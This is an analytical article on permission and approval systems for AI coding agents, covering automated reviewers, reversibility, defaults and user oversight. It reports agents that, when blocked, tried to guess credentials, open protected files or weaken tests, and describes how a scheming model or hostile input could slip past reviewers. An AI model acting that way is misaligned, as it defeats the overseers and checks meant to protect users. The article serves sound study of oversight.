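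*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test, focused on this difficulty using 128 requests for routine work on software systems. Each request made the user's goal clear but left open which things the agent could change, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. Auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions among the 253 changes the agents tried to make.

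Part of the problem was that almost 37% of the changes were edits inside the project, which never reached the reviewer. Anthropic exempts these edits because developers can reverse them, but Ji and colleagues found that agents could sometimes use them to achieve the same effect as a dangerous command. The reviewer still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones among the 160 that did reach it.

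Ji and colleagues say their 81% doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they tested deliberately ambiguous requests. The 81% figure shouldn't be applied to a normal week's work. But people do give vague instructions, and "clean up old branches" would fit easily into this test. Anthropic later required users to name exactly what they are approving, which addresses some of these mistakes but leads to more blocks for people who believe they have already given permission.

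### Commands that hide their effects

Even a reviewer who fully understands the request may be unable to tell what a command will do. For example, `make clean` runs whatever instructions the project's Makefile defines for `clean`. These normally delete temporary files, but in another project the same command could delete the source code.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, tested auto mode on 682 coding tasks with a risk of harm. With no approval system, 19.7% ended in harm, compared with 14.8% under auto mode. They also tested it on 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. There, auto mode reduced the harm rate only from 71.6% to 62.7%.

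These figures come from a setup that differs from the product Anthropic sells. The agent was GLM-5.3-Flash, a Chinese model, and an OpenAI model replaced Anthropic's reviewer. The comparison without approval also used different surrounding software. But Wu and colleagues made a cleaner comparison inside Claude Code, keeping the agent and reviewer model the same. They ran each command in a disposable copy of the workspace and gave the reviewer a short report of what had changed. Harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the larger set of tasks, and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the tasks with hidden effects.

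The reports seem to help more than stricter instructions would. When the reviewer had the conversation but no report, it blocked 61.8% of harmless commands that looked identical to dangerous ones, compared with 1% when it had the report. The method works best for files, because the system can try a command on a copy and discard the copy if the reviewer objects. It can't send an email or place an order as a trial and then undo it.

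### Beyond coding, and under attack

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, offer some evidence about other kinds of work. They tested Claude Code's auto mode on 97 banking, Slack, travel and office tasks by offering it tool calls that the tasks didn't require. The calls ranged from reading the wrong file to paying a stranger, and the scoring counted an irreversible payment 27 times as heavily as a harmless read. With this weighting, auto mode allowed about 30% of the unnecessary calls. Four research systems allowed 8% to 13% in their main tests.

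However, auto mode refused only 1.3% to 2.5% of a set of legitimate calls, while the other systems refused 5% to 40% of the same set. Turning auto mode on lowered the agent's task completion rate by only 3.4 percentage points. An unnecessary call isn't necessarily dangerous, and some users would accept this balance. But the 0.4% and 17% come from coding, so they are weak evidence of how the same approach would work in a banking app.

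Anthropic also commissioned Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to test the reviewer against deliberate attacks. Anthropic tried to fix the weaknesses Apollo found, and the miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Some of those attacks came from a set that Anthropic had never seen. Anthropic cautions that these figures don't estimate the miss rate in normal use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

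Trajectory Labs, another outside company, tested whether hostile content could lead an agent to do something harmful. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. The reviewer can explain only a little of this, because the average success rate was 0.09% with the checks off. For GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the rate fell from 19.03% with full access to 5.83% with Auto-review. But Auto-review also keeps the sandbox on, so the test doesn't separate the reviewer's effect from the sandbox's. OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

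### No guarantee

Anthropic warns that auto mode "does not guarantee safety", and OpenAI says Auto-review is "not a deterministic security guarantee". OpenAI's testers found that adversarial input could sometimes mislead Auto-review into approving commands.

Willison objected to auto mode on the day it came out because a model may judge the same action differently on different occasions, and he doesn't trust protection against hostile instructions that depends on such judgments. He wanted coding agents to run by default in a sandbox that predictably restricts access to files and network connections. After Anthropic published its test results in August, he still asked for more independent confirmation of the results on attacks, and said he would put more effort into keeping agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

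The companies can reply that people's answers to prompts aren't predictable either, and that a sandbox can't decide whether the user wanted a particular email or deletion outside it. Neither reply is a reason to go without a sandbox. OpenAI advises users who see too many routine requests to adjust the boundary first, instead of teaching the reviewer to approve them.

A reviewer may also fail if the agent is hiding its intentions. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a scheming model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which Auto-review does not check. Anthropic's reviewer could still block such a model if one of its actions broke a rule, since it ignores the agent's explanations. It would be much less likely to catch a series of actions that each looked reasonable. OpenAI recommends additional monitoring for such cases, including of the model's reasoning.

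## The case for varying the level by action and track record

When an agent cleans up old branches, a single autonomy level for the whole session will probably be too strict for listing them or too loose for deleting them from the server. Products already treat some actions differently, and some researchers would base the whole setting on such distinctions.

An agent's freedom could depend on the consequences of each action, such as whether anyone can undo it, who will see it and what it costs. That freedom could also grow as the agent builds a good record or as the user gets to know it. The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, supports both ideas. Its companion report on agents recommends matching human oversight to an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements for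 agents that have proved reliable. The contributors call this "graduated autonomy" and want autonomy to be "earned rather than granted by default".

### Sorting actions by whether anyone can undo them

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, divide actions into five classes and suggest a default for each.

| Class | Meaning | Default |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Act |
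| Restorable | The agent can put back exactly what was there | Act, then notify the user |
| Compensable | A further step gives an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time |
| Irreversible | Nobody can recall the result or make up for it | Never act alone |

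An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. Making a backup can therefore move an action into a lower class. An agent that copied all the old branches before deleting them could in principle restore them, so it might only need to notify the developer afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi don't let backups lower the class of a disclosure, however, because a message can't be taken back once someone has read it.

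Other schemes give more weight to who is affected and how much money is involved. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) rates drafting an email as fully reversible, notifying a customer as hard to reverse, and moving funds as irreversible. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) scores agents on twelve features, including how many people a mistake could affect. One high score is enough to put an agent in the top risk tier, because an average could hide a serious danger among eleven minor ones.

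If agents asked for approval only before irreversible actions, they might rarely need to ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined almost a million tool calls from the company's public API and estimated, using Claude's classifications, that 0.8% were irreversible. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, so the share could be much higher for an agent that mostly sends email or places orders.

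However, Waghmare and Sufi found no reduction in prompts when they applied their own classes to recordings of 2,158 agent runs. In the 1,209 runs without an attack, their system would have asked 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or writes. Their system did better on attacks. It would have asked before all 29 harmful actions they could identify, while the simpler rule would have asked before 18. The difference came entirely from treating web requests as a possible way to leak data. A policy that asked only about the most severe actions would have asked 1,087 times, but before only nine of the 29 harmful actions.

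Undoing an action can also cause damage. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file from a snapshot, they erased whatever a colleague had added since. Merging the versions preserved the colleague's work if it was in a different paragraph, but a person had to resolve edits to the same line. Reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. A tool's name alone is therefore a poor guide to whether someone can reverse its effects.

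### When asking is worth the interruption

These classes don't settle how large a risk must be before it justifies a prompt. An expected-cost rule does, using four quantities:

- *p* is the chance that the action is harmful.
- *L* is the loss if a harmful action goes ahead.
- *d* is the chance that the person catches a harmful action when asked.
- *c* is the cost of the interruption.

If the agent doesn't ask, the expected loss is *pL*. If it asks, the person still misses a share 1 − *d* of harmful actions, so the expected cost is *p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c*. Asking is cheaper when

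*p*(1 − *d*)*L* + *c* < *pL*, which simplifies to ***p* × *d* × *L* > *c***.

Suppose a harmful deletion would cost $10,000 and an interruption costs $0.50 (30 seconds of someone's time at $60 an hour). Let *d* be 0.136, the catch rate Anthropic measured among paid testers. If one deletion in 1,000 is harmful, asking is worth 0.001 × 0.136 × $10,000 = $1.36, so the agent should ask. If one in 10,000 is harmful, asking is worth only $0.136, so it shouldn't. The break-even point is about one in 2,700.

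Asking a reviewer who caught every harmful deletion would be worthwhile down to a risk of one in 20,000. People's inattention is therefore a reason to ask them less often and to rely more on other protections. At a risk of one in 10,000, an automated reviewer with the 89% catch rate from the same experiment would be worth $0.89 per check, so it would pay for itself even if each check cost as much as interrupting a person.

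The rule also differs from the recommendation in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* to ask before every purchase. With the same *c* and *d*, asking about a $20 purchase is worthwhile only if there is more than an 18% chance that the whole $20 would be wasted.

The calculation leaves out the loss from mistakenly refusing harmless actions, and it treats *d* as fixed, although people may pay less attention as prompts accumulate. It also treats a one-in-a-million chance of losing $10 million as equivalent to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000. A small company might survive the smaller loss but not the larger one. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) addresses this by limiting the probability of a severe loss, regardless of the average loss.

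### Horvitz's thresholds

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) derived a related rule for LookOut, a Microsoft program that estimated from a user's open email the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability, LookOut opened the calendar, asked the user or did nothing.

Call the probability *q*. The program can act (*A*) or not (¬*A*), and the user can have the goal (*G*) or not (¬*G*). Horvitz gives each of the four outcomes a utility, a number for how good it is for the user. The expected utilities are:

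- acting: *q* · *u*(*A*, *G*) + (1 − *q*) · *u*(*A*, ¬*G*)
- not acting: *q* · *u*(¬*A*, *G*) + (1 − *q*) · *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*)

Setting these equal and solving for *q* gives the threshold

*q\** = *K* / (*K* + *B*),

where *B* = *u*(*A*, *G*) − *u*(¬*A*, *G*) is the benefit of acting when the user wants it, and *K* = *u*(¬*A*, ¬*G*) − *u*(*A*, ¬*G*) is the harm of acting when the user doesn't. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the program should act only when it is more than 90% sure.

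Asking adds a third option, with two more utilities. The values below are only an illustration.

| Choice | User wants the action | User doesn't want it |
|---|---:|---:|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Applying the same formula to each pair of neighbouring choices gives two thresholds. Asking becomes better than doing nothing at *q* = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, and acting becomes better than asking at *q* = 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. The program should do nothing when *q* is below 0.2, ask when it is between 0.2 and 0.9, and act when it is above 0.9.

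The expected-cost rule is equivalent to Horvitz's threshold between asking and acting if an action is harmful exactly when the user doesn't want it, so that *p* = 1 − *q*. Compared with acting, asking costs *c* if the user wants the action and saves *dL* − *c* on average if they don't. Horvitz's formula then gives *q\** = (*dL* − *c*) / *dL* = 1 − *c*/*dL*. With the figures for the branches, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.96% sure the user wants the action. The expected-cost rule has no threshold for doing nothing because it assumes the agent will go ahead unless someone stops it. LookOut needed one because it offered help that nobody had requested.

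Horvitz also expected the thresholds to change during the day. An unwanted action does more harm if the user is concentrating on something else, so the threshold for acting should be higher. If the user is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, and the threshold can be lower. LookOut let users enter the utilities or set the thresholds themselves.

### What a question costs

Small changes in the cost of asking can greatly change when an agent should ask. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) considers a robot that can attempt a repair or first ask a person, whose answer is right 80% of the time. A wrong repair costs 10 units more than a right one. If a question costs 1 unit, the robot should ask unless its own diagnoses are right more than 82% of the time. This threshold falls to 59% at 3 units and 24% at 6 units. At 10 units, the robot should never ask.

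The cost also depends on what else is waiting for the person's attention. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, modelled several agents that share one person. An agent with other work can benefit from asking early because it can continue while it waits. But asking may delay the answer to another agent's question, so no rule that considers each agent separately is optimal. In simulations, their method of coordinating the questions reduced total costs by 18% to 31% on average compared with three standard rules.

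Limiting the number of questions an agent can ask may save more of users' attention than estimating the value of each question. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that weighs the expected benefit of a question against the effort of answering it. The agent matched or beat the best manually tuned methods in the paper's tests. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tests an adapted version on customer-service tasks with simulated users. The adapted version used slightly more of the users' attention than agents with no limit and scored lower on the tasks (47.4 compared with 49.4). Capping agents at one to three questions reduced the attention used by 36% to 73% and kept 86% to 94% of the task score.

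Zhang and colleagues exempted authentication and mandatory confirmations from the cap. Their results therefore support limiting an agent's optional questions, but provide little evidence on whether to limit permission prompts before a payment or a deletion.

### Estimating the chance of harm

All these rules require an estimate of how likely an action is to be wrong, and the user's request often gives little help with that. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on software operations and prompt injection tasks. The agents proposed 143 actions outside what the user had authorised. Neither the request nor the tool results explicitly prohibited 132 of them.

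Reviewers may also disagree. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had language models play a cautious, a pragmatic and a compliance-minded reviewer, and asked them to rate 125 actions by coding agents. Their agreement was only moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer rated 87 actions safe, and the cautious one rated 45 safe. Turan deliberately included many hard cases, and human reviewers might agree more or less than the simulated ones.

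Judging reversibility seems to have a similar problem. With AI assistance, Sufi reviewed 148 of the draft classifications in *Can You Undo It?* and agreed with 75. Sufi put another 67 in a more serious class, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it.

The size of the loss matters as much as its probability. Turan assumed that letting the most dangerous actions through was 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and found that sending almost everything to a person gave the smallest overall loss, but acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would change this result. In the branches example, reducing *L* from $10,000 to $1,000 lowers the value of asking from $1.36 to $0.136 at a risk of one in 1,000, which reverses the decision. A developer who doesn't know whether a colleague has a copy of a branch could easily misjudge *L* by a factor of ten. Broad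 classes are therefore easier to defend than a precise threshold, even if people disagree about borderline cases.

### Agents that stop themselves

An agent can use its own uncertainty to decide when to ask. In 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the agent asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

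Claude often stopped to get a decision or information rather than permission. It stopped to have the user choose between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval in 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that features such as plan mode may affect the results. The data also predate auto mode, which discourages such questions.

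An agent that can't finish a task may try to get around whatever is blocking it. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) introduces a benchmark to test whether coding agents ask for help during software repairs with deliberate faults and access restrictions. Some agents instead tried to guess credentials, open protected files or weaken the tests that their code had to pass.

Agents are also often overconfident. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success after finishing a task. In the worst case, a Gemini model predicted a 77% success rate and achieved 22%. An agent that estimated 77% every time would never have triggered a rule to ask when confidence is below 70%, despite failing more than three-quarters of the time. Telling agents to look for bugs in their work improved the estimates but didn't remove the overconfidence. *Do Large Language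 Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models remained overconfident even after repeated failures, although some, particularly Claude models, became much less so.

An agent's decision to stop is therefore a useful extra reason to involve a person, but its decision to continue is much weaker evidence that an action is safe.

### Earning autonomy from a record

An agent's past results give an estimate of its reliability that doesn't depend on its own confidence. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, Google DeepMind, 2026) proposes spending caps and mandatory oversight for agents with little reputation, and minimal intervention for trusted ones. An agent whose reputation fell suddenly would automatically lose its permissions.

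*Soei* (2026) applies this to coding agents, with five levels from suggesting code to deploying it unattended. An agent earns a level separately for each class of task by meeting a standard on a fixed set of tests. It loses the level if its results get worse, for example after a model upgrade. This condition matters because the provider can replace the model behind an agent while the agent's name and permissions stay the same.

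*PegasusAI Studio* applies a similar principle to scientific workflows. Its agents can already read data and edit files in the user's own workflow folders without approval, but they need permission for every workflow submission. *PegasusAI Studio* calls for evidence that agents can reliably resubmit repaired workflows without human correction before they are allowed to do so unattended.

An agent's track record can overstate its reliability if people have corrected its mistakes. Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions, five of them wrong, and its user rejects those five. The project suffers no damage, but without the user the agent would have made five wrong deletions. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) therefore separates an agent's uncorrected success rate from the quality of the work after correction. Only the uncorrected rate shows how the agent would perform alone.

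Ruling out rare harms also takes a very long record. If an agent has taken *n* similar, independent actions without harm, the true risk could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. To show that the risk is below the break-even point of one in 2,700, the agent would need about 8,000 deletions without harm. At 20 deletions a week, that would take almost eight years. A provider could reach that number much sooner by combining records from many customers, but safe deletions in one company's project may be a poor guide to the risk in another's.

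An agent's record on easy tasks may be weak evidence of how it will perform on hard ones. Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent could inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. People can also overestimate an agent's abilities without any such manipulation. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), people who saw a model answer one question correctly became too confident that it could answer another. One model calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question.

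Users may also learn from experience when to step in. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions individually but interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. However, in Anthropic's API data, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, where a record of easy work is least informative. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

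## Whether people keep the setting they are given

A default protects only the people who keep it. Studies of pensions and other choices have found that many people keep the default, sometimes for years. But many drivers switch off some safety features, and many Claude Code users loosened their settings while manual approval was still the default.

### Why defaults hold

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) describes three reasons why people stay with a default. Changing it takes effort. People may also read it as a recommendation from whoever chose it. Once they have it, they judge the alternatives against it, so switching means giving something up. People usually weigh losses more heavily than gains of the same size.

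In Claude Code, effort is probably the weakest of these, because pressing Shift+Tab in the terminal changes the mode. The default may have more influence as advice, especially because Anthropic announced auto mode with evidence that it was safer than manual review. The starting point could matter too, since switching may feel like a loss of control to a developer used to Manual mode and a loss of time to one who started in auto mode.

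### Automatic enrolment in a pension

The classic field study is *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2000). It used records from a large health care and insurance company that changed the default for its 401(k), a US workplace retirement account, on April 1, 1998. Before then, employees had to sign up. Afterwards, the company enrolled new employees automatically and put 3% of their pay into a money market fund, but they could opt out or change the rate at any time.

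After 3 to 15 months in the job, 86% of the automatically enrolled employees were saving, compared with 37% of employees who had joined the year before and had to sign up. The default also influenced how much people saved. Of the automatically enrolled savers, 76% contributed exactly 3%, a rate that only about 10% of other savers chose. Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees treating the 3% as advice. They also cite reports from two other employers. At one, 80% of employees were still at the default rate after two years, and at the other, 65% were still there after about one year.

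The default lowered some people's savings while raising others'. Madrian and Shea estimate that about 12% of the new employees were contributing 3% but would otherwise have saved at a different rate, usually a higher one. An intermediate default for agents, such as auto mode, might likewise attract both developers who would have run the agent unchecked and some who would have read every command.

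The long-run effect on savings seems to be much smaller. *Smaller than We Thought?* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared about 62,000 employees who joined nine firms in the year after a new automatic savings policy with about 56,000 who joined in the year before. Extrapolating from the first year of employment, as early studies did, suggests that these policies raise saving by 2.6% of income, but the more complete estimate was 0.6%. Some of the difference arises because people change jobs and withdraw their savings, which has no obvious equivalent for agents. But employees without automatic enrolment also raised their contributions over time and closed much of the gap with those who had it. A default for agents might likewise affect new users more than experienced ones, who have had time to find another setting.

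Some of these pension plans also raised each employee's savings rate on a schedule unless the employee opted out. Across 21 plans, only 43% of employees accepted the increase on the first date, and 29% did on the third. Acceptance was 60% to 63% in a larger set of plans run by Vanguard, an investment company. Choi and colleagues suggest that each increase may have been more noticeable to employees in the 21 plans. If a provider raises an agent's autonomy level and tells users about it, as Anthropic did in August, more of them might therefore refuse the change, but that would be a poor reason not to tell them.

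### How large the effect is on average

Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out choices, with 73,675 participants. On average, making an option the default increased its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points for yes-or-no choices. But the effect varied widely. It was clearly positive in 46 comparisons, unclear in ten and clearly negative in two.

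Defaults had larger effects in consumer decisions, and in studies where people were likely to see the default as a recommendation or as the status quo. Jachimowicz and colleagues found no clear effect of effort, but few of the studies varied how hard it was to opt out. Two coders also had to judge which of the three reasons applied in each study, because most of the original researchers hadn't measured them.

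Averages like this can be too high if researchers tend not to publish disappointing results. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and found, if anything, that studies with larger effects were missing. They advise caution because their tests are less reliable when results vary so much.

A later dispute concerned a broader collection of more than 400 results on "nudges", which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Mertens and colleagues originally estimated an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations. *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias* (Maier, Bartoš and colleagues, 2022) reduced this to 0.04 after correcting for publication bias. For changes to the structure of a choice, the category that includes defaults, the average fell from 0.58 to 0.12. The uncertainty around the corrected figure runs from zero to 0.43, so Maier and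 colleagues consider the evidence for this category undecided.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) challenges an assumption behind the correction. The correction uses a statistical model in which true effects are spread evenly on both sides of the average, yet 91% of the published estimates are positive. If the average is close to zero, the model implies that nearly half the true effects are negative and that researchers left most of those results unpublished. But the published results would look much the same if most nudges had small positive effects and a few had large ones. Even under the model that Maier and colleagues used, the effects in the intended direction average 0.26. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, rejects both the original and the corrected average because the studies are too different to combine.

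Neither average is therefore a good basis for predicting how many people will keep an agent's autonomy setting. The pension study is more informative about choices that people make once and then forget. Permission prompts, like safety features in cars, repeatedly interrupt people while they are trying to do something else.

### Features that drivers switch off

A lane departure system alerts drivers who drift out of their lane without signalling, and newer versions also steer the car back. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, sends observers to dealerships to record which features are on when owners bring their cars in for service. This avoids relying on drivers' memories.

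IIHS's first study, of Hondas, found lane departure warning switched on in only a third of the cars and forward collision warning switched on in all but one (*Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers*, 2017). Later observations covered more makes. The table combines results from 2016 with results collected in 2023 for *Drivers' use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention* (Cox, Reagan and Cicchino, 2024). All the systems kept whatever setting the driver had last chosen.

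| Feature | On in 2016 | On in 2023 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Front crash warning or automatic braking | 93% | 96% |
| Lane departure warning or prevention | 51% | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | Not studied | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | Not studied | 14% |

Drivers were most likely to switch off features that interrupted them often. Lane departure alerts are much more frequent in normal driving than collision warnings, partly because many drivers change lanes without signalling. In 2016, drivers were also more likely to have lane warnings on in cars that used vibration (54%) than in cars that used sound (46%).

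By 2023, most of the manufacturers in the study used vibration, and almost all the cars could steer themselves back into the lane. The later sample included many Mazdas and Volvos, whose drivers usually kept the systems on, but use also rose among drivers of Fords and Hondas. More people kept the feature on after manufacturers made it less annoying, but some manufacturers had also made it harder to turn off. Systems controlled through a settings menu were 15% more likely to be on than those with a button, after Cox and colleagues accounted for differences such as the make and age of the car. This is some evidence that people are more likely to keep a setting when changing it takes more effort.

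The factory setting also seems to matter. According to the manual for one Mazda model, speed warnings are off when the car is new, and only 22% of the Mazdas in the study had the visual warning on. For the other manufacturers, the figure was as high as 90%. Cox and colleagues had to assume that other Mazda models came with the same setting.

### A default that returns at every start

European rules are stricter about speed assistance, which warns drivers or slows the car when they exceed the limit. Which?'s *Is technology ruining new cars* explains that the system must be on whenever the car starts, even if the driver turned it off on the previous journey. Drivers who don't want it therefore have to turn it off every time they drive.

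Many drivers make that effort anyway, though surveys disagree about how common this is. IAM RoadSmart (2025), a British road safety charity, reported that 46% of UK drivers in a survey regularly turned speed assistance off, complaining of constant beeping, vibrations and inaccurate speed readings. In Brake's *Choosing a new vehicle*, 10.9% of respondents said they had switched it off.

The difference between features is more consistent. In both surveys below, drivers turned off lane-keeping assistance more often than the other features cited. In a German survey of more than 500 truck drivers, 56% turned it off, according to ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026). Trans.info reports from the same survey that 16% turned off speed assistance and 5% turned off emergency braking. In a European survey of car drivers, about a third turned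 off lane-keeping assistance, according to FIA. In the same survey, 12.8% switched off adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, according to FIA Region I's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2026).

An agent could also return to its default at the start of every session. This would protect a developer who turned off the checks for one task and forgot to turn them back on. It would do less for someone who found the default unbearable, because they could create a shortcut that skips the checks and use it every time.

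### How Claude Code users changed their settings

Manual approval was Claude Code's default, but experienced users relied on it less than new ones. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent almost twice as often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's explanation that new users rarely need to interrupt because they approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

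The increase may overstate how much individual users changed. The data included only people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who wanted a more independent agent from the start may have been more likely to become such heavy users. Even among these users, most sessions still involved some manual approval.

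By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule to allow certain shell commands, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed programs such as Python or Node, which can run almost any code. It is unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules, so the share of active users who had given the agent a way to run almost anything without a prompt could be 48% or about 24%.

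Sixty-two percent of users had used bypass mode or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command, and 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Some of these users may have done this only once, for a harmless command, and some of the bypass sessions may have run in isolated containers, as Anthropic recommends. But a large share of the work clearly ran without manual approval, despite the default.

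### Learning or fatigue

One explanation is that people learn what suits them. Anthropic describes the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign of growing trust, but acknowledges that some users may have been adjusting the product to their existing preferences. The longest stretches of uninterrupted work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily instead of jumping with each new model, so better models were probably not the only cause.

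Skill at the task may also make it reasonable to delegate more. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that each prompt led to about five actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. A smaller difference remained after Anthropic accounted for the type and value of the work. However, the study measured how much the agent did between prompts, not how many safety checks the user had removed.

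The other explanation is that an annoying default pushes people into a riskier setting than they would otherwise choose. The payroll software company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue with permission prompts was pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. The broad Python rules fit this explanation too, since a developer tired of approving one test script can stop the prompts by allowing every Python command, as some of OpenAI's staff did in Codex. Learning alone also can't easily explain why new users were already approving everything automatically in a fifth of their sessions, although some of them may have learned to trust agents by using other products.

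The explanation matters because it can change which default is safer. Suppose a quarter of sessions run unchecked when manual approval is the default. Suppose also that people in the remaining sessions are very careful and miss only 5% of dangerous actions, while an automated reviewer misses 17%, as auto mode did in Anthropic's March test. If dangerous actions are equally common in all sessions, the share that gets through is:

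| Why people run the agent unchecked | Manual approval as default | Automated reviewer as default |
|---|---:|---:|
| They would do so with either default | 29% | 38% |
| Permission prompts drive them to it | 29% | 17% |

In the first case, the same quarter of sessions runs unchecked whatever the default, so manual approval is safer because careful people do better than the automated reviewer in the rest. In the second, the reviewer is the safer default because everyone who would have turned off checks to avoid the prompts stays with it. The two defaults would be equally safe if about 43% of the unchecked sessions were due to the prompts. The assumed 5% miss rate is generous to manual approval, since the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment missed 86% of dangerous commands. With a miss rate that high, the automated reviewer is the safer default in both cases.

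### What the August change could reveal

Anthropic's figures on allow rules and bypass mode date from June, two months before auto mode became the default. Data on people who joined after August 14 could help separate the two explanations, learning and fatigue, because these users have seen few permission prompts. It would need to show how often they start sessions in bypass mode and whether they do so more as they gain experience. If they move to bypass mode as quickly as earlier users did, learning is the more likely explanation. If they don't, fatigue becomes more plausible, although auto mode may also give the agent as much independence as they have learned to want.

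Comparing users with the same number of sessions but different numbers of prompts would be more informative. If fatigue is the cause, those who saw more prompts should be more likely to turn the checks off. For sessions since August, the same test could count harmless actions that the reviewer blocked by mistake instead of prompts. Enterprise and API customers kept the old default for longer, so Anthropic could check whether bypass use fell first among individual and Team subscribers.

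Figures from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, suggest that automated review can reduce the annoyance of interruptions. Only about 7% of chats in its Auto-review mode are interrupted at least once. That figure doesn't measure whether people who had been running the agent unchecked returned to a safer mode.

Those people are also the hardest to reach with a new default. A Claude Code user who had saved bypass mode as a preference received at most one prompt in August asking whether to switch. The change could have a larger effect on someone who had written a broad Python rule but never chosen a mode. That person moved to auto mode, which sets such rules aside and sends the commands to the reviewer, so the new default may have added checks to their work.

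People who use agents for shopping or email may behave differently from programmers. An agent that asks before each purchase might interrupt its user once a week. That is closer to the frequency of collision warnings than of lane departure alerts, so the user would have less reason to turn the prompts off. But an agent that asks before sending each of fifty emails a day could be as annoying as one that asks before every shell command.

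## Whether people catch dangerous actions when asked

Manual approval protects a project only if users refuse dangerous actions. Their everyday approval records can't show whether they do, because most permission prompts are for harmless commands, and a developer who reads every command will approve nearly all of them, as will one who reads none. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers through a research company and arranged for each to see one dangerous command. 910 of them approved it.

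### One dangerous command per session

The testers worked on coding tasks in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the research company recorded the tester's answer. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands. The testers refused 143 of them (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers refused six that auto mode allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated from these by subtraction.

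| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester and auto mode had both checked every command, they would have stopped 943 between them, or 89.6%. That is 76 percentage points more than the tester alone, but only about half a point more than auto mode alone, and the tester would still have to answer every prompt.

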